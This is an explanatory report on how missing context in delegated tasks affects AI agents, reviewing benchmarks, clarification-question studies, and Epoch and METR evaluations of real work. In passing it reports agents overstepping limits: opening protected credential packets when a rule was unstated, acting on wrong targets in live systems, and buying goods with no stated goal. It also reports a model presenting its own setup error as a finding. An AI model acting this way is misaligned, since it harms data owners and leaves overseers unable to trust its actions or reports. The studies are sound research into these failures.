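Spangher and colleagues call the remainder a gap and don't claim to have proved that it is tacit knowledge. When two people examined texts that scored much higher with the trained model than on the criteria, they often mentioned clear writing, a surprising turn or a new idea. It is hard to write instructions that tell a reader or a model exactly when a text has those qualities, even though they are easy to name.

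The gap affects which text a model picks. When the two methods disagreed about which paper in a group would be highly cited, the trained model was right 4.4 times as often as the other method. For accepted answers to mathematics questions, it was right only 1.4 times as often. Like the weaker method, an agent that follows a written briefing perfectly knows only what the written criteria contain, so getting better at following instructions would not supply what they leave out.

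Adding more description doesn't overcome this limit, because a summary of someone's past decisions can't contain more information about their preferences than the decisions themselves. But a prompt can include some of those decisions, such as four old reports with a note on which ones the manager's boss liked. These may convey part of what the manager can't describe, though far less than a model can learn from thousands of examples. Spangher and colleagues think written instructions will probably be enough when the gap is small, but suggest leaving the judgement to people when it is large and models can't learn the rest from examples.

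These shares don't apply directly to a single principal, because the study measures preferences that a group shares and treats personal taste as noise. The gap tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgement, which might mean that one person's wishes are easier to write down than a group's. Some certainly are, such as the boss's preference for reading only the first page. Others may become clear only when she rejects a draft, and public records of votes or prizes wouldn't show how many of those she has.

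## Agents given incomplete tasks and a chance to ask

Removing requirements from a prompt shows what an agent can't guess, but in ordinary work the agent could also ask. In several recent experiments, researchers removed information from longer tasks in which agents use tools and can make clarification requests (questions to the principal about the task, before or during the work). Counting these requests would be an easy way to measure missing context if agents asked about everything they lacked.

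### Forty-eight tasks in seven versions

AM-Bench is the largest of these experiments and the source of the division into goal, situation and constraint gaps. Huang and colleagues adapted 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks, including setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and scheduling meetings. Each task has a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the situation or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. The researchers also edited the descriptions of the agent's tools, which might otherwise have revealed what the task left out. Some tools were distractors that offered other goals or data sources, and others gave access to protected information.

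Five models from the DeepSeek, GPT and GLM families attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs. Nobody answered the agents' questions. A program counted a run as a success only if the agent finished the task and kept to the constraints in the complete version, even if it had never seen them.

| Version | Finished | Kept to the constraints | Success | Tokens (thousands) |
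|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106.9 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126.7 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119.5 |
| Situation ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181.1 |
| Situation missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166.0 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125.9 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138.1 |

Goal gaps mostly stopped agents from finishing. Situation gaps were almost as harmful and used the most tokens, about 60 percent more than the complete version. Agents probably spent many of these tokens finding and comparing possible data sources. For example, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness called distractor tools for the situation in 75 percent of runs with an ambiguous situation and 1 percent of runs with full information.

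When the constraints were left out, agents finished slightly more often than with full information, but every finished run broke a rule. A principal who looked only at the finished work would not have noticed the violations.

The models that did best with full information weren't the most successful without it. GPT-5.6 Sol fell 67 points, from 84 percent success on complete tasks to an average of 17 percent on the incomplete versions, while GLM-5.3 fell 45 points, from 69 to 24 percent. In Ask2Decide, by contrast, two models of very different ability lost almost the same amount. Measurements of missing context made with one model may therefore not hold for another.

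### What answers could have added

Since nobody answered the agents, Huang and colleagues had to estimate what answers would have been worth. Whenever an agent asked something, they replaced the result of that run with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. Runs without a question kept their actual result:

estimated success = average of (1 − C) · J + C · F

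Here C is 1 if the agent asked a question and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it didn't, and F is the average success of the three matching runs with full information.

When the goal was missing, agents asked a question in 31.8 percent of runs. Those runs succeeded 4.8 percent of the time, compared with 80.3 percent for the matching runs with full information. If the runs where agents asked had succeeded at the full-information rate, overall success would rise by 0.318 × (80.3 − 4.8), or about 24 percentage points, from 12.5 to 36.6 percent.

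| Version | Success lost compared with complete version | Runs with a question | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 51.6 points | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 64.0 points | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Situation ambiguous | 48.7 points | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Situation missing | 57.1 points | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 42.8 points | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 76.5 points | 4.9% | 3.2% |

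With the constraints missing, answers would have raised success only from 0 to 3.2 percent, because agents rarely asked. Those that did ask would have benefited about as much as the others, succeeding in an estimated 65 percent of runs.

Agents did worse when the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous, but they also noticed a missing goal more often. With answers to their questions, they would have done better with no goal than with a vague one. An agent given only the name of an input file can tell that something is missing, whereas one asked for "a suitable summary" can write one without asking.

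The estimate generously assumes that one question restores everything the researchers removed, including things the agent didn't ask about, and it ignores any rule the agent broke before asking. On the other hand, agents might ask more questions if they expected a reply.

### Breaking rules that nobody stated

It seems unfair to mark an agent down for breaking a rule it never received, and some tasks also included instructions that could lead the agent to break it. In the scheduling task, the agent has to find three times for a customer meeting and draft an invitation. The complete request forbids opening protected profiles and validation packets, and the description of the packet tool warns that it exposes credentials and is not needed. The version with missing constraints removes both the ban and the warning and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful",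 so an agent that opens the packet is arguably following instructions.

The score measures how much difference the missing information makes, and an agent can cause harm without being at fault. If the analyst's report reveals everyone's commissions, the sales manager has the same problem whether or not anyone had told the analyst to leave them out. The same agents almost always followed the rules when they had them, so the failures come from the missing information rather than an inability to follow the rules. The agents also didn't need the protected material, since with full information they finished just as often without it.

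This justifies counting the violations, but the 4.7 percent is still a poor estimate of how often agents follow unstated rules in ordinary work, because inviting agents to look at protected material is worse than saying nothing about it. A fairer test would remove only the ban, and compliance would probably be higher. The benchmark does show that agents can finish their work without the rules, so nothing in the task itself forces them to stop and ask.

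### What agents gained when someone answered

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, gave agents someone to ask. They took tasks from three benchmarks covering office work in a simulated company, software repair and the use of varied software tools. A language model identified pieces of each request that seemed important and hard to guess, and the researchers deleted one or two of them. They then ran agents on the shortened requests and sorted the gaps by what happened:

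| Class of gap | Results of repeated runs | Possible example in the sales office |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | Every run fails | Which data source to use |
| Divergent | Some runs succeed, and the results vary | How to compare the merged regions with last year |
| Benign | Every run reaches the same successful result | When the financial year ends, if an old report shows it |
| New task | Every run fails in the same way but does what the shortened request asks | Which region to cover, if the request now seems to mean all of them |

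Of 233 shortened office requests, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, 15 were benign and 18 were new tasks. Sorting by results avoids judging from the wording how serious a gap is, but it needs enough runs. An agent that succeeds 30 percent of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing three runs in a row, which would make a divergent gap look outcome-critical.

Pu and colleagues excluded requests from the final benchmark if removing a detail turned them into different but complete tasks. For example, a request for users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request for all users when the age range is removed. This exclusion makes sense for a benchmark that tests whether agents ask for missing information, since the agent has no reason to ask about a request that seems complete. But a principal who forgets to mention the age range would send the same request, so the benchmark leaves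 out some of the gaps that are hardest to notice.

A second language model was given the full request and played the user, answering only questions about the deleted parts. The researchers chose 100 tool-use tasks that capable models could solve when nothing was missing. In the table, a task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Attempts with a question | Solved without asking | Solved with asking | Points gained per question |
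|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 72% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% | 0.15 |

The last column divides the gain in overall score by the number of questions asked across all attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 32 more tasks and asked 186 questions over three attempts per task, so each question added 0.17 points. That is about six questions for each additional task solved. GPT-5.2 gained the same 32 points but asked more than twice as many questions.

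Asking helped less elsewhere. In the office tasks, asking added 4 to 7 points. With full information, the models solved 54 to 69 percent of those tasks. In software repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 percent of attempts and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81 percent and gained 22 points.

Pu and colleagues also varied how the prompt described the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the user was a busy executive who shouldn't be disturbed, the model asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points on a measure of partial progress. With the original prompt, it asked 186 and gained 23.3. When the user was a supervisor waiting to answer, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. The first 62 extra questions added 6.6 points, and the next 80 added 2.3. The model seems to have asked the more valuable questions first, although these were separate runs and the 2.3-point difference could be chance.

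Asking also recovered much of the loss from omitting what LHAW calls constraints, between 29 and 45 points on the tool-use tasks. This is consistent with AM-Bench, which uses the word differently. LHAW's constraints are mostly parameters, such as a budget or what makes a customer a "top" customer. An agent that has to list top customers needs a way to rank them, so it is likely to notice that the request doesn't give one, but it can finish the list without considering whether it is allowed to open a certain file.

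### Training a model to ask better questions

A model can learn to ask more useful questions. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to help people describe images. They started from very detailed descriptions of photographs and split each into separate details. They then hid between 1 and 15 of the details and had a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. During training, Qwen could ask a simulated user one question per hidden detail before writing its own description. Its reward was

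reward = hidden details in the final description / all hidden details

For each request, the model made 32 attempts, and training reinforced those that scored above average. Suppose five details are hidden and the average attempt recovers two. An attempt that recovers four scores 0.8 against an average of 0.4, so training makes its questions more likely. Details that the model can guess from the request tend to appear in every attempt, so they raise the average too and give no attempt an advantage. The method therefore favours questions about details the model couldn't have worked out alone.

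Before training, the model recovered 14.8 percent of the hidden details without asking anything and 27.7 percent with its questions. After training, it recovered 13.6 percent without asking and 78.2 percent with questions. It was no better at guessing, so nearly all of the gain came from asking better questions.

The trained model didn't learn when to stop asking questions. When it could choose how many to ask, it asked fewer and recovered 7 to 13 points less. Training with a simulated user who might lose patience didn't help, even when the test user was also impatient.

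The researchers then tested the model with 76 people, each of whom described six photographs and could stop answering at any time. People answered an average of 2.8 questions from the trained model and 4.9 from the untrained one. With the trained model, the questions and answers were longer, but each round took 440 seconds instead of 534, and the final images matched the photographs better. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the gain over the person's first request was 0.016 with the trained model and 0.009 with the untrained one. These differences are small, and the study didn't ask whether people were more satisfied. People had the photograph in front of them, whereas a principal may not know exactly what they want.

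Pranav M R and colleagues make the broader point that people don't omit details from requests at random. People often leave out what seems obvious to them, even if the recipient could reasonably interpret the request in several ways. The study doesn't measure this, but the participants did leave out useful details they could see in the photograph.

If this is right, experiments that remove information at random or by importance misrepresent real requests. One of AM-Bench's versions removes the goal entirely, but few managers would send such a request. The sales manager would be more likely to leave out that the report needs totals, which is obvious to everyone, and that the commissions must stay out, which is obvious only to people in the office. The two omissions may feel the same to the manager, but a model can guess only the need for totals. Constraint gaps are probably more common in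 real requests than in a benchmark that gives each kind of gap equal weight, because people rarely think about a rule that everyone around them already follows.

### Agents that carry on without a task

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, tested an extreme goal gap. They took 400 moments from the middle of tasks in a simulated household, a science laboratory and an online shop, and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The agent could still see its earlier actions and what was in front of it. The instructions told it to choose its next action or ask the user a question.

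| Model | Household: acted | Laboratory: acted | Shop: acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |

In most of the remaining responses, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek asked what the task was. The biggest factor was whether the surroundings suggested an obvious next step. For example, a household agent that has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe will probably open the safe. In such situations, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7 percent of its responses, compared with 28.9 percent when it still had to choose an object or a destination.

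Carrying on is sometimes reasonable, because the earlier actions came from a real task and are evidence of what the user wanted. Opening a safe also does little harm, unlike buying something. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus observed that nobody had stated the goal, reasoned that it must have selected grey curtains for a reason, and bought them. DeepSeek took 960 actions in the shop and acknowledged in 920 of them that the requirements were missing. A language model judged that all 920 depended on details of the goal that the agent didn't have.

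An agent can therefore notice a gap and still not ask about it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found the same in older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the models labelled more than half of a set of ambiguous questions as ambiguous when asked to judge them, but they asked for clarification at most about 5 percent of the time when asked to answer them. Background passages made them even less likely to ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026) also cites a tool-use benchmark in which agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them.

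Training may be partly responsible. Liu and colleagues trained seven models on recordings of successful tasks and found that the models attended less and less to the task description and more to their current surroundings. The next step in such recordings is often predictable without knowing the goal, so a model can learn to imitate it without using the goal. A training method that penalised ignoring the goal raised Qwen3-8B's average success on unfamiliar kinds of tasks from 42.5 to 47.6 percent.

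### Acting on the wrong thing

A wrong guess in a simulated shop does no harm, but agents also work on systems where a mistake can delete a company's data. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built UnderSpecBench from 69 tasks in deploying and running software, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. They based each task on a documented incident, a security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool. They wrote 32 versions of each request, varying how clearly it stated the intended action, how precisely it identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents worked in a sealed copy of the system and didn't need approval for their actions.

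The five combinations of model and harness acted on the wrong target or exceeded the intended scope in 27 to 46 percent of all runs. Many runs ended without any action, and among those in which the agent acted, the share was 56 to 68 percent. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek V4. Two of the three are small, so stronger models may do better.

An unclear target was by far the most dangerous gap in a request. When the request named the exact target, 68 percent of the runs in which the agent acted were correct and stayed within scope. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", that share fell to 9 percent, and agents acted on the wrong object 75 percent of the time. Unclear wording about the action did less harm, reducing the share of correct, in-scope runs from 51 to 29 percent.

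Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would have affected a shared or live system (64.0 percent of runs) as when it would have stayed contained (65.5 percent). A human newcomer who didn't know which database to delete would probably be much more careful with the live one.

Agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but not consistently more often as the action became vaguer. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 30 percent of runs with the clearest wording of the action, 63 percent with wording two steps vaguer, and 50 percent with the vaguest. In Ji and colleagues' explanation, an agent that sees three old branches can ask which one to delete, but an agent given a vague intention has nothing specific to ask about.

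### The number of questions as a measure

Agents' questions contain some information about missing context. In AM-Bench, five of the six incomplete versions rank in the same order by how much success agents lost and by how often they asked. A missing goal comes first, followed by a missing situation, an ambiguous goal, an ambiguous situation and ambiguous constraints. The sixth version, missing constraints, caused the largest loss but the fewest questions. Two other results also suggest that questions are informative. Agents in LHAW asked more about critical gaps than benign ones, and *Ask or Assume* (2026) describes a coding system that asked little on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

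The number of questions can differ for every task, as the length of a handover can, and the questions come from the agent that will do the work. A principal who asked the agent to list its questions about the quarterly report and the spreadsheet conversion would probably get more for the report.

The count is still too low, and the reason is easier to see if one breaks asking into steps. *Ambig-SWE*, a study of coding agents, distinguishes detecting that information is missing, asking a targeted question, and making use of the answer. The expected number of useful questions is then

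expected useful questions = Σ nᵢ · aᵢ · uᵢ

The sum runs over all the gaps in the request. For each gap i, nᵢ is the chance that the agent notices it, aᵢ the chance that it asks about the gap once noticed, and uᵢ the chance that it gets a usable answer and acts on it. If the product of the three were the same for every gap, the count would be proportional to the number of gaps. But suppose the product is 0.5 for situation gaps and 0.05 for constraint gaps. A request with four situation gaps would then lead to two useful questions on average, while one with four constraint gaps would lead to 0.2, so the count would make the second request look almost complete.

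Agents are least likely to notice missing information when the request makes sense without it, as with an unstated prohibition or a forgotten age range. Even when they notice a gap, they may not ask about it, as the curtain purchase shows. They may also stop work without asking. In 112 of 141 runs with the goal missing, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness left the task unfinished without breaking a rule, but it asked for information in only 55 of those runs.

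The number of questions an agent asks also depends on factors unrelated to the task. In AM-Bench, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47 percent of incomplete runs in the NullClaw harness and in 3 percent in OpenClaw. In UnderSpecBench, Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32 percent of runs in its own developer's harness and in 10.5 percent in another. In LHAW, describing the user as a waiting supervisor instead of a busy executive more than doubled the number of questions. Training can also reduce the number of questions while increasing the information conveyed, as it did in the study with photographs. Question counts are therefore comparable only between tasks that the same model attempts in the same harness with the same instructions.

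To correct for gaps the agent doesn't notice, a principal could write a complete briefing, remove facts one at a time, and record how often the agent asks about each. If it asks about 8 of 10 removed facts about the situation, the real number of missing facts of this kind in an ordinary briefing is probably about 1.25 times the number it asks about.

The correction hardly works for constraints. If the agent asks about only 1 of 10 missing rules, its true rate of asking could be between 0.3 and 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence, so the manager would have to multiply the count by something between 2 and 400. If the agent asks about none of them, the manager has no count to multiply. The manager would do better to ask the head of finance which rules are missing.

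## AI work judged by the people who set it

In the experiments that removed information from requests, researchers could attribute a failure to missing context because they knew what they had taken out. Nobody has a list of what the agent lacked in a real workplace, but missing context is still an attractive explanation when the work falls short, partly because it implies that a better briefing would help. Epoch AI and METR have both tested AI on real tasks and had the work judged by something close to the principal's own standard. Epoch used tasks from its own staff, and METR had maintainers of open-source projects review code changes.

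One way to tell missing context from missing ability is to ask whether an equally skilled outsider with the same materials would have made the same mistake. An outside analyst would also take the sales figures from the wrong source, but wouldn't add up a column incorrectly. A mistake can come from missing ability even if one more sentence in the briefing would have prevented it. For example, a sentence about stray black squares improved GPT-5's documents in GDPval, but no human professional would have needed it.

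### Forty comments on one article

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes an early trial in February, in which the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand three of his own tasks to AI. For one task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write an article about how well people had forecast AI progress. Ho gave the model the survey questions and results and told it to look at earlier articles for style. The first draft had no graphs or links and left out some of the survey questions.

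Ho then gave two rounds of feedback, about forty comments of one or two sentences each. The next versions had graphs and links, but also new problems. The writing was still stilted and often inaccurate, and Ho decided he would rather start from scratch. He blames weak data analysis and graphing, as well as "insufficient context about my writing preferences".

Forty comments add a lot of context, so of these cases, this one comes closest to rerunning the same task with a fuller briefing. Most of the remaining problems were probably due to ability, since getting facts right or putting a label in the correct part of a graph doesn't require knowledge of Epoch. The stilted style is harder to classify, because Ho may have preferences that he can't put into words. The case also covers only one article, written by a model that newer ones have surpassed.

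### Epoch's employee standard

In October, Epoch ran a larger test with six models and 11 tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) list five task areas in *The Epoch Brief*: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about as much context as a new hire would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

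In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) scored AI models' work on each task against the points on which Epoch would judge an employee's work. A score of 100 percent meant that Epoch could safely automate the task. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent, and Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision on every task. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65 percent of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier items first. However, the researchers had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and keeping it would have raised the average.

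Epoch gave the models a newcomer's materials but held them to the standard of established employees. A new hire would ask colleagues questions, get comments on a first draft, and probably have several weeks before anyone expected full-quality work. A skilled person working alone from the same folder might also have missed some rubric items, and the models' failures on those items would be the ones to attribute to missing context.

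*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second test in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. If they had the same materials, as the models did in October, the 17-point difference must come from how they used the briefing, including how well they looked things up, rather than from what Epoch left out of it.

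Two Claude models reached the standard of a contractor in analysing a data centre. A contractor has the relevant skill but is an outsider to Epoch. If contractors and employees differ mainly in how well they know Epoch, then the models fell short of employees on that task mostly because they lacked context. But Epoch's employees may also be better at the work than its contractors, in which case part of the shortfall comes from ability.

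### Which faults more context could fix

The table uses the test of the skilled outsider to sort the faults Epoch's staff reported. The sorting is a judgement, since Epoch didn't rerun the tasks with more information.

| Fault | Would a skilled outsider make it? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a setup error as a finding | No | Ability |
| Relying on first attempts | Rarely | Ability |
| Preferring its own output to better human work | Sometimes | Ability |
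| Failing to pick out the key findings | Sometimes | Mostly ability |
| Cluttered chart, despite many examples | Rarely | Mostly ability |
| Reusing existing ideas | Quite possibly | Undecided |
| Article in the wrong style | Yes, at first | Context, then undecided |

The setup error is the clearest case. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important result about what the models could do. Even a researcher who had never heard of Epoch would have suspected the token limit. A line about token limits in the briefing would probably have prevented this mistake, but the next experiment could go wrong in a different way.

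A principal could also tell an agent to revise its work several times before submitting it. This might well help, though the instruction contains no information about the workplace. It would help less with a model that rates its own output above better human work, since such a model may miss what needs revising.

The chart is a less clear-cut case. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style and still put too much information in its chart, whereas an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. Examples are supposed to convey preferences that people can't describe, but Hong and colleagues found that models were generally weak at picking up patterns from them. More examples might have helped a little. But a cluttered chart communicates badly in any organisation, so a good designer from outside Epoch would have avoided this fault without any examples.

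Picking out key findings depends partly on the audience. Any careful analyst can often spot the most important number in a dataset, but a result may be familiar to Epoch's readers and surprising to everyone else. When a model reuses existing ideas, the cause is even more ambiguous. The model may be unable to think of anything better, or it may not know that Epoch has already considered and dropped the idea. Epoch could test this by giving the model a list of past projects and seeing whether its proposals improve.

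The overall scores also don't show whether the models lacked context or judgement. The best models did well on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worse on open-ended ones such as designing informative experiments. Either cause would produce this pattern, because open-ended tasks leave more unsaid and call for more judgement. The results for open-weight models (those anyone can download) are easier to interpret. Mantell and Stewart report that these models struggled even on the well-defined tasks, where missing context should have mattered least.

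### Code that passes the tests and still fails review

Software offers a cleaner comparison because automated tests and a maintainer can both judge the same piece of work. In March 2026, METR published a review by four active maintainers of Python projects, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and one each from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests that addressed issues in SWE-bench Verified, along with 47 human-written ones that the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know which were which. The AI submissions came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

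The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human submissions, even though all of them had once been good enough to merge. On average, they rated these submissions 90 percent of the way to mergeable, so most of the disagreement was about finishing touches. METR treats 68 percent as the best score anyone could expect and scales the AI results accordingly. On that scale, the acceptance rate for AI submissions averaged 24 percentage points below their pass rate on the automated tests.

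The unscaled figures show more clearly where submissions were lost. The first and last rows below are approximate averages over the five models, calculated from METR's counts, and the middle row is a further calculation.

| | Share of all attempts |
|---|---|
| Passed the automated tests | 56% |
| Would have been accepted, at the human rate of 68% | 38% |
| Accepted by the maintainers | 21% |

The maintainers accepted a little under 40 percent of the AI submissions that had passed the tests. After adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR estimates that they would still reject about half of such submissions.

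When they rejected a change, it was mainly because it didn't properly solve the problem, broke other code, or was of poor quality. Unstated standards can explain only some of these rejections. A change that doesn't solve the problem in the issue usually fails because of something the agent knew about. Poor quality can result from either unstated standards or ordinary mistakes, since METR counts both verbose code and departures from the project's conventions. A good programmer would avoid verbosity in any project but has to learn each project's conventions.

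The reasons for rejection also changed from model to model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate hardly rose, but many submissions that would have failed the tests now failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models, even though it passed the tests about as often as the two newest Claude models. All five models worked on the same issues in the same harness, so the differences suggest differences in ability, or at least in how readily each model picks up the conventions around it.

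The gap between tests and maintainers also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. We would expect this if each project had its own unwritten standards and some had more of them than others. But pytest and Sphinx had only one reviewer each, so the difference could reflect one strict reviewer.

Some features of the review favoured the AI. The maintainers ignored the projects' usual requirement that a change come with its own tests, and the human solutions averaged only about 17 lines. But the agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise in response to comments, which is how many of them learn what a project expects. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents are incapable of passing review. It thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the remaining problems, which is a reasonable guess, though the study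 didn't test it.

### Standards that the agent could have looked up

An earlier, smaller study, METR's *Research Update* from August 2025, is more useful for separating the two causes because METR checked what the agent could have known. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis, and passed the maintainers' tests in 38 percent of attempts. METR's staff then examined 15 submissions by hand and judged that none could be merged as is.

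The researchers had considered whether the issues were too brief, or whether developers had discussed the details somewhere the agent couldn't see. They read all 18 issues and concluded that none required private knowledge. Both projects are well documented, their developers discuss everything in public, and the prompt included an instruction to search the repository if anything was ambiguous.

| Fault | Passed the tests (4 submissions) | Failed the tests (11) | Where the agent could have found the standard |
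|---|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% | The issue and the existing code |
| Too few tests | 100% | 91% | Tests for similar code |
| Missing or poor documentation | 75% | 89% | Documentation for similar code |
| Formatting and similar errors | 75% | 73% | The project's checking tools |
| Other poor quality | 50% | 64% | Partly general skill |

The last column is an interpretation, not part of METR's results. Missing tests and documentation look like goal gaps, because the issues asked for a new function and seldom mentioned either. A newcomer could have closed these gaps by looking in a neighboring folder. The formatting errors are an ignored instruction, in the terms used for removed requirements. The prompt told the agent to run any formatting checks that the project had, yet about three quarters of the submissions still contained errors that such checks usually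 catch.

Two of METR's examples show gaps that arose in different ways. In one, the agent had to write a function that cuts up text without splitting emoji. Its code worked, but it counted the characters itself when the project already had a function for that. A search would have closed this situation gap. In the other, a maintainer had commented that the new feature should work much like an existing one and had linked to the code. The agent's version ignored any custom settings the user had registered, while the maintainers' version respects them, so the agent probably hadn't followed the comparison with the existing feature far enough.

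Only the third looks like context the agent couldn't easily have found. The issue was a request for a function that applies an operation to each item in a list. The agent's version returned the list afterwards and skipped empty positions, while the maintainers' version did neither. METR's reviewer thought the instructions left both points open and didn't count either against the agent. The project's tests didn't cover either point.

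Each fault was small. METR estimates that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a submission that passed the tests mergeable, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original work took. This figure is very rough, because there were only four such submissions and the reviewers weren't the original authors.

### How much of the gap is unstated standards

METR's March figures put a rough upper limit on how much a better briefing could narrow the gap between passing the tests and satisfying the maintainer. The gap was 35 percentage points, from 56 to 21 percent. About 18 of those points would have remained even if the AI submissions had been as good as the human ones, because the maintainers also rejected a third of the human ones. A briefing on the project's standards would be unlikely to recover those points, since the human contributors had already met the standards once. A better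 briefing could therefore be expected to recover at most the other 17 points, about half of the gap.

The ceiling is uncertain because it depends on only 47 human submissions. The true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be between 54 and 80 percent, which would put the ceiling between about a quarter and two thirds of the gap. The real share is lower than the ceiling because the 17 points also include changes that didn't work or broke something else.

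"Unstated" can also mean either missing from the request or missing from everything the agent could read. In the August study, most of the faults in code that passed the tests involved standards that the issue didn't state, but nearly all of those standards were visible in the repository. Very few of the faults therefore came from a lack of information that only the maintainers could supply. The agent mostly lacked the habit of checking how the project does things. Newer models are probably better at this, as the improvement in code quality from one Claude model to the next suggests.

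Epoch's tests don't allow even a rough percentage. The faults its staff describe in most detail are mainly ones that a skilled outsider would have avoided, but staff are more likely to describe a vivid mistake than a missed preference. The average score also doesn't show which rubric items depended on inside knowledge.

These results probably understate the importance of missing context in an ordinary office. The projects in METR's August study keep their discussions public, so the agent could read almost everything a new contributor could. The sales manager's analyst has a folder of old reports but no record of the rule that the head of finance must approve the figures. Like the agent in METR's reviews, the analyst might produce competent work that the principal can't accept, but searching could not have prevented this failure.

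A decisive test would take fairly little work. The maintainers could write a page on what they expect of a contribution, and METR could run the same models with and without it. The maintainers could then review both sets of contributions without knowing which set was which.

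## How much briefing a delegated task is worth

A page of standards from the maintainers might have improved the code that agents submitted in METR's reviews, but someone would have had to spend time writing it. A briefing is worth writing only if it saves more time than it takes, and the principal has to decide how much to write before seeing any work. The GDPval paper has a formula that helps with this decision, although OpenAI used it to estimate how much time AI could save professionals.

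### Adding briefing time to GDPval's formula

Patwardhan and colleagues imagine a professional who gives a task to a model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task alone if the result isn't good enough. Their formula leaves out the time it takes to explain the task. With briefing time B added, it becomes

expected time = B + M + R + (1 − w) · H

Here M is the model's working time, R is the review time, w is the chance that the model's work is good enough, and H is the time the professional would need without the model. Delegating saves time only if the total is less than H, so B must be less than w · H − M − R.

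On the 220 tasks in the public part of GDPval, professionals averaged 404 minutes to do a task themselves (H) and 109 minutes to review a model's output (R). GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39 percent against professionals. The paper defines a win as beating the professional, but CoinGeek gives 38.8 percent for wins and draws together, so the figure probably includes ties. Without any briefing, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which leaves 44 minutes for briefing before delegation stops saving time. A model has to succeed about 28 percent of the time to make up for the time spent on review, and GPT-4o, at 12.5 percent, would have taken the professional an extra hour.

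GPT-5 reached 39 percent with prompts that already contained the full context, and it did worse when the researchers shortened them. A principal starting from nothing would therefore have 44 minutes to both write a prompt of GDPval's quality and collect the reference files.

An hour added to an existing briefing for one task has to raise the win rate by about 15 percentage points to save as much time as it takes, because each point saves 1 percent of 404 minutes, or about 4 minutes.

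These averages probably overstate how much time the model saves. Models won most often on tasks of up to two hours, so failures are concentrated among the tasks that take longest to redo. The result is also sensitive to H, which the professionals estimated themselves. If H were 10 percent lower, the time left for briefing would fall by 36 percent, from 44 to 28 minutes.

However, the formula sets a high standard, because it counts any result worse than a professional's as a failure. When other experts rated the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's, they considered about 29 percent of it bad or catastrophic, and their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". A principal who redid only the bad and catastrophic work would redo about 18 percent of tasks instead of 61 percent, and would have nearly 220 minutes for briefing.

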